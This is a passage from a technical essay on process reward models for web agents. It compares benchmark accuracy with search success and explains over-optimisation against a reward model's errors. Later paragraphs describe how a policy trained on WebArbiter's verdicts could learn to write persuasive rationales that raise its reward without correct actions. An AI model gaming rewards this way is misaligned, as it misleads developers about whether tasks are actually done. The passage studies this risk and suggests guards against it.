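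Even trajectory accuracy is a poor estimate of an agent's success rate. With its own checklists, the larger Web-Shepherd ranked every step correctly on 80% of the benchmark's 20 WebArena tasks, but the agents it guided completed 35% to 39% of the tasks in WebArena-lite. In the benchmark, the candidates always include a right action and the history never contains a mistake. In live search, every candidate may be wrong, the history may contain mistakes, and the agent may need more steps than the expert did.

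### Comparing scores from different states

Best-of-n search compares actions proposed at the same point in a run. Tree search can return to an earlier page, so it also has to compare the reward model's scores from different states. A pairwise test doesn't measure whether scores from different states are comparable.

To see why this matters, suppose a reward model's score is the true value of the action plus an amount that depends only on the state:

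r(s, a) = V(s, a) + b(s)

Within one state, b(s) is the same for every action and cancels out, so the reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 100%. It does not cancel out in tree search, which compares actions from different states. Suppose the best action on a search page has a true value of 0.7 and the best action on an irrelevant help page has a true value of 0.3. If the reward model adds 0.5 to every action on the help page because the page looks tidy and informative, the best action there will score 0.8, and the tree search will continue from the help page.

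Web-Shepherd's scores change over a run, partly because they are designed to measure how much of the checklist is complete. In the 60 runs that Kim's team examined, scores rose steadily in successful runs and stayed fairly flat in failed ones. This could help a tree search find the branch that has made the most progress. It could also make a poor action late in the task score higher than a good action near the start, and keep the search on a branch it should abandon.

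In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, whenever an action scored lower than the previous step's action, the agent received the reward model's written feedback and revised its choice. This raised the GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate from 23.64% to 26.67% with the smaller Web-Shepherd and to 27.88% with the larger one, gains of five and seven tasks. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, and less than half as large as those from best-of-5 search. The rule can also make the agent revise a good action. One of Web-Shepherd's common mistakes was to give scrolling a low score even when it would have revealed the information the agent needed.

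Reward models that only compare pairs of actions give a search no score to store and compare with the scores of actions on other pages. WebArbiter's prompt, for example, describes one current page and two responses to it, so a developer who wanted to compare actions across pages would have to change the prompt and test the new comparisons separately. Benchmark builders could test this ability directly by pairing actions from different states of the same task and labelling them by how often agents succeed after each one.

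### Optimising against a reward model's mistakes

The more strongly a search or training method optimises the score, the more it favours actions that the reward model overrates, which is called over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model gives 1% of wrong actions a higher score than any right one. It will get about 99% of pairs right, but a search that executes the highest-scoring candidate will fail whenever one of these overrated actions is present. With one right candidate, this happens about 4% of the time if there are four wrong candidates and 63% of the time if there are a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

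A benchmark of ordinary size can hardly detect mistakes this rare. In the 445 test cases of ToolPRMBench, an error rate of 1% would produce four or five wrong answers, which is fewer than the likely number of doubtful labels, judging by the human check. Two reward models with error rates of 1% and 0.1% would therefore look the same on the benchmark but behave very differently under heavy optimisation.

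Kim and colleagues looked for signs of over-optimisation in their search results. To compare runs, they took the reward at each run's last step and subtracted the average reward of its earlier steps. With the smaller Web-Shepherd model, runs with a higher adjusted reward succeeded more often. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, adjusted reward had no clear relation to success. They conclude that Web-Shepherd is less prone to over-optimisation.

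The result shows that Web-Shepherd's reward carried information about success under mild optimisation, with five candidates per step, but it doesn't show what would happen under stronger optimisation. A better test would increase the number of candidates from 5 to 20 and then to 100, and measure both the reward and the agent's success rate. If the reward kept rising while the success rate fell, the search would have begun to select actions that the reward model scores too highly.

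Reinforcement learning puts much stronger pressure on a reward model than best-of-5 search does, because it changes the policy. WebArbiter once approved a click on the wrong element because the rationale named the right one. In best-of-5 search, this mistake matters only when the policy produces a wrong click with a correct rationale. A policy trained on WebArbiter's verdicts could learn to write persuasive rationales whether or not its clicks were correct, which would raise its reward without improving its actions.

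The evidence from search therefore may not hold for training. Kim and colleagues leave training an agent with their reward models to future work, as do Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues tested theirs only in search. Fan's team used reinforcement learning, but to train a judge rather than an agent. Training on 800 of the labelled runs raised the judge's StepAcc on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task in AgentProcessBench has five runs, so the judge may have seen many of the test tasks in training unless the team kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split. The experiment did not test whether an agent would benefit from the improved judge.

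PRO-CUA trains computer-using agents on a PRM's scores without executing the scored actions, so no outcome reveals when a score is too high. Developers can guard against this risk by regularly letting the agent attempt whole tasks and checking the outcomes without the reward model. They can also retrain the reward model on the mistakes it missed, as Wang's team did with its critic. A fixed benchmark becomes a poorer guide to a reward model's usefulness as a policy learns from that model, because the policy makes fewer of the mistakes in the benchmark and more of the ones the reward model misses.
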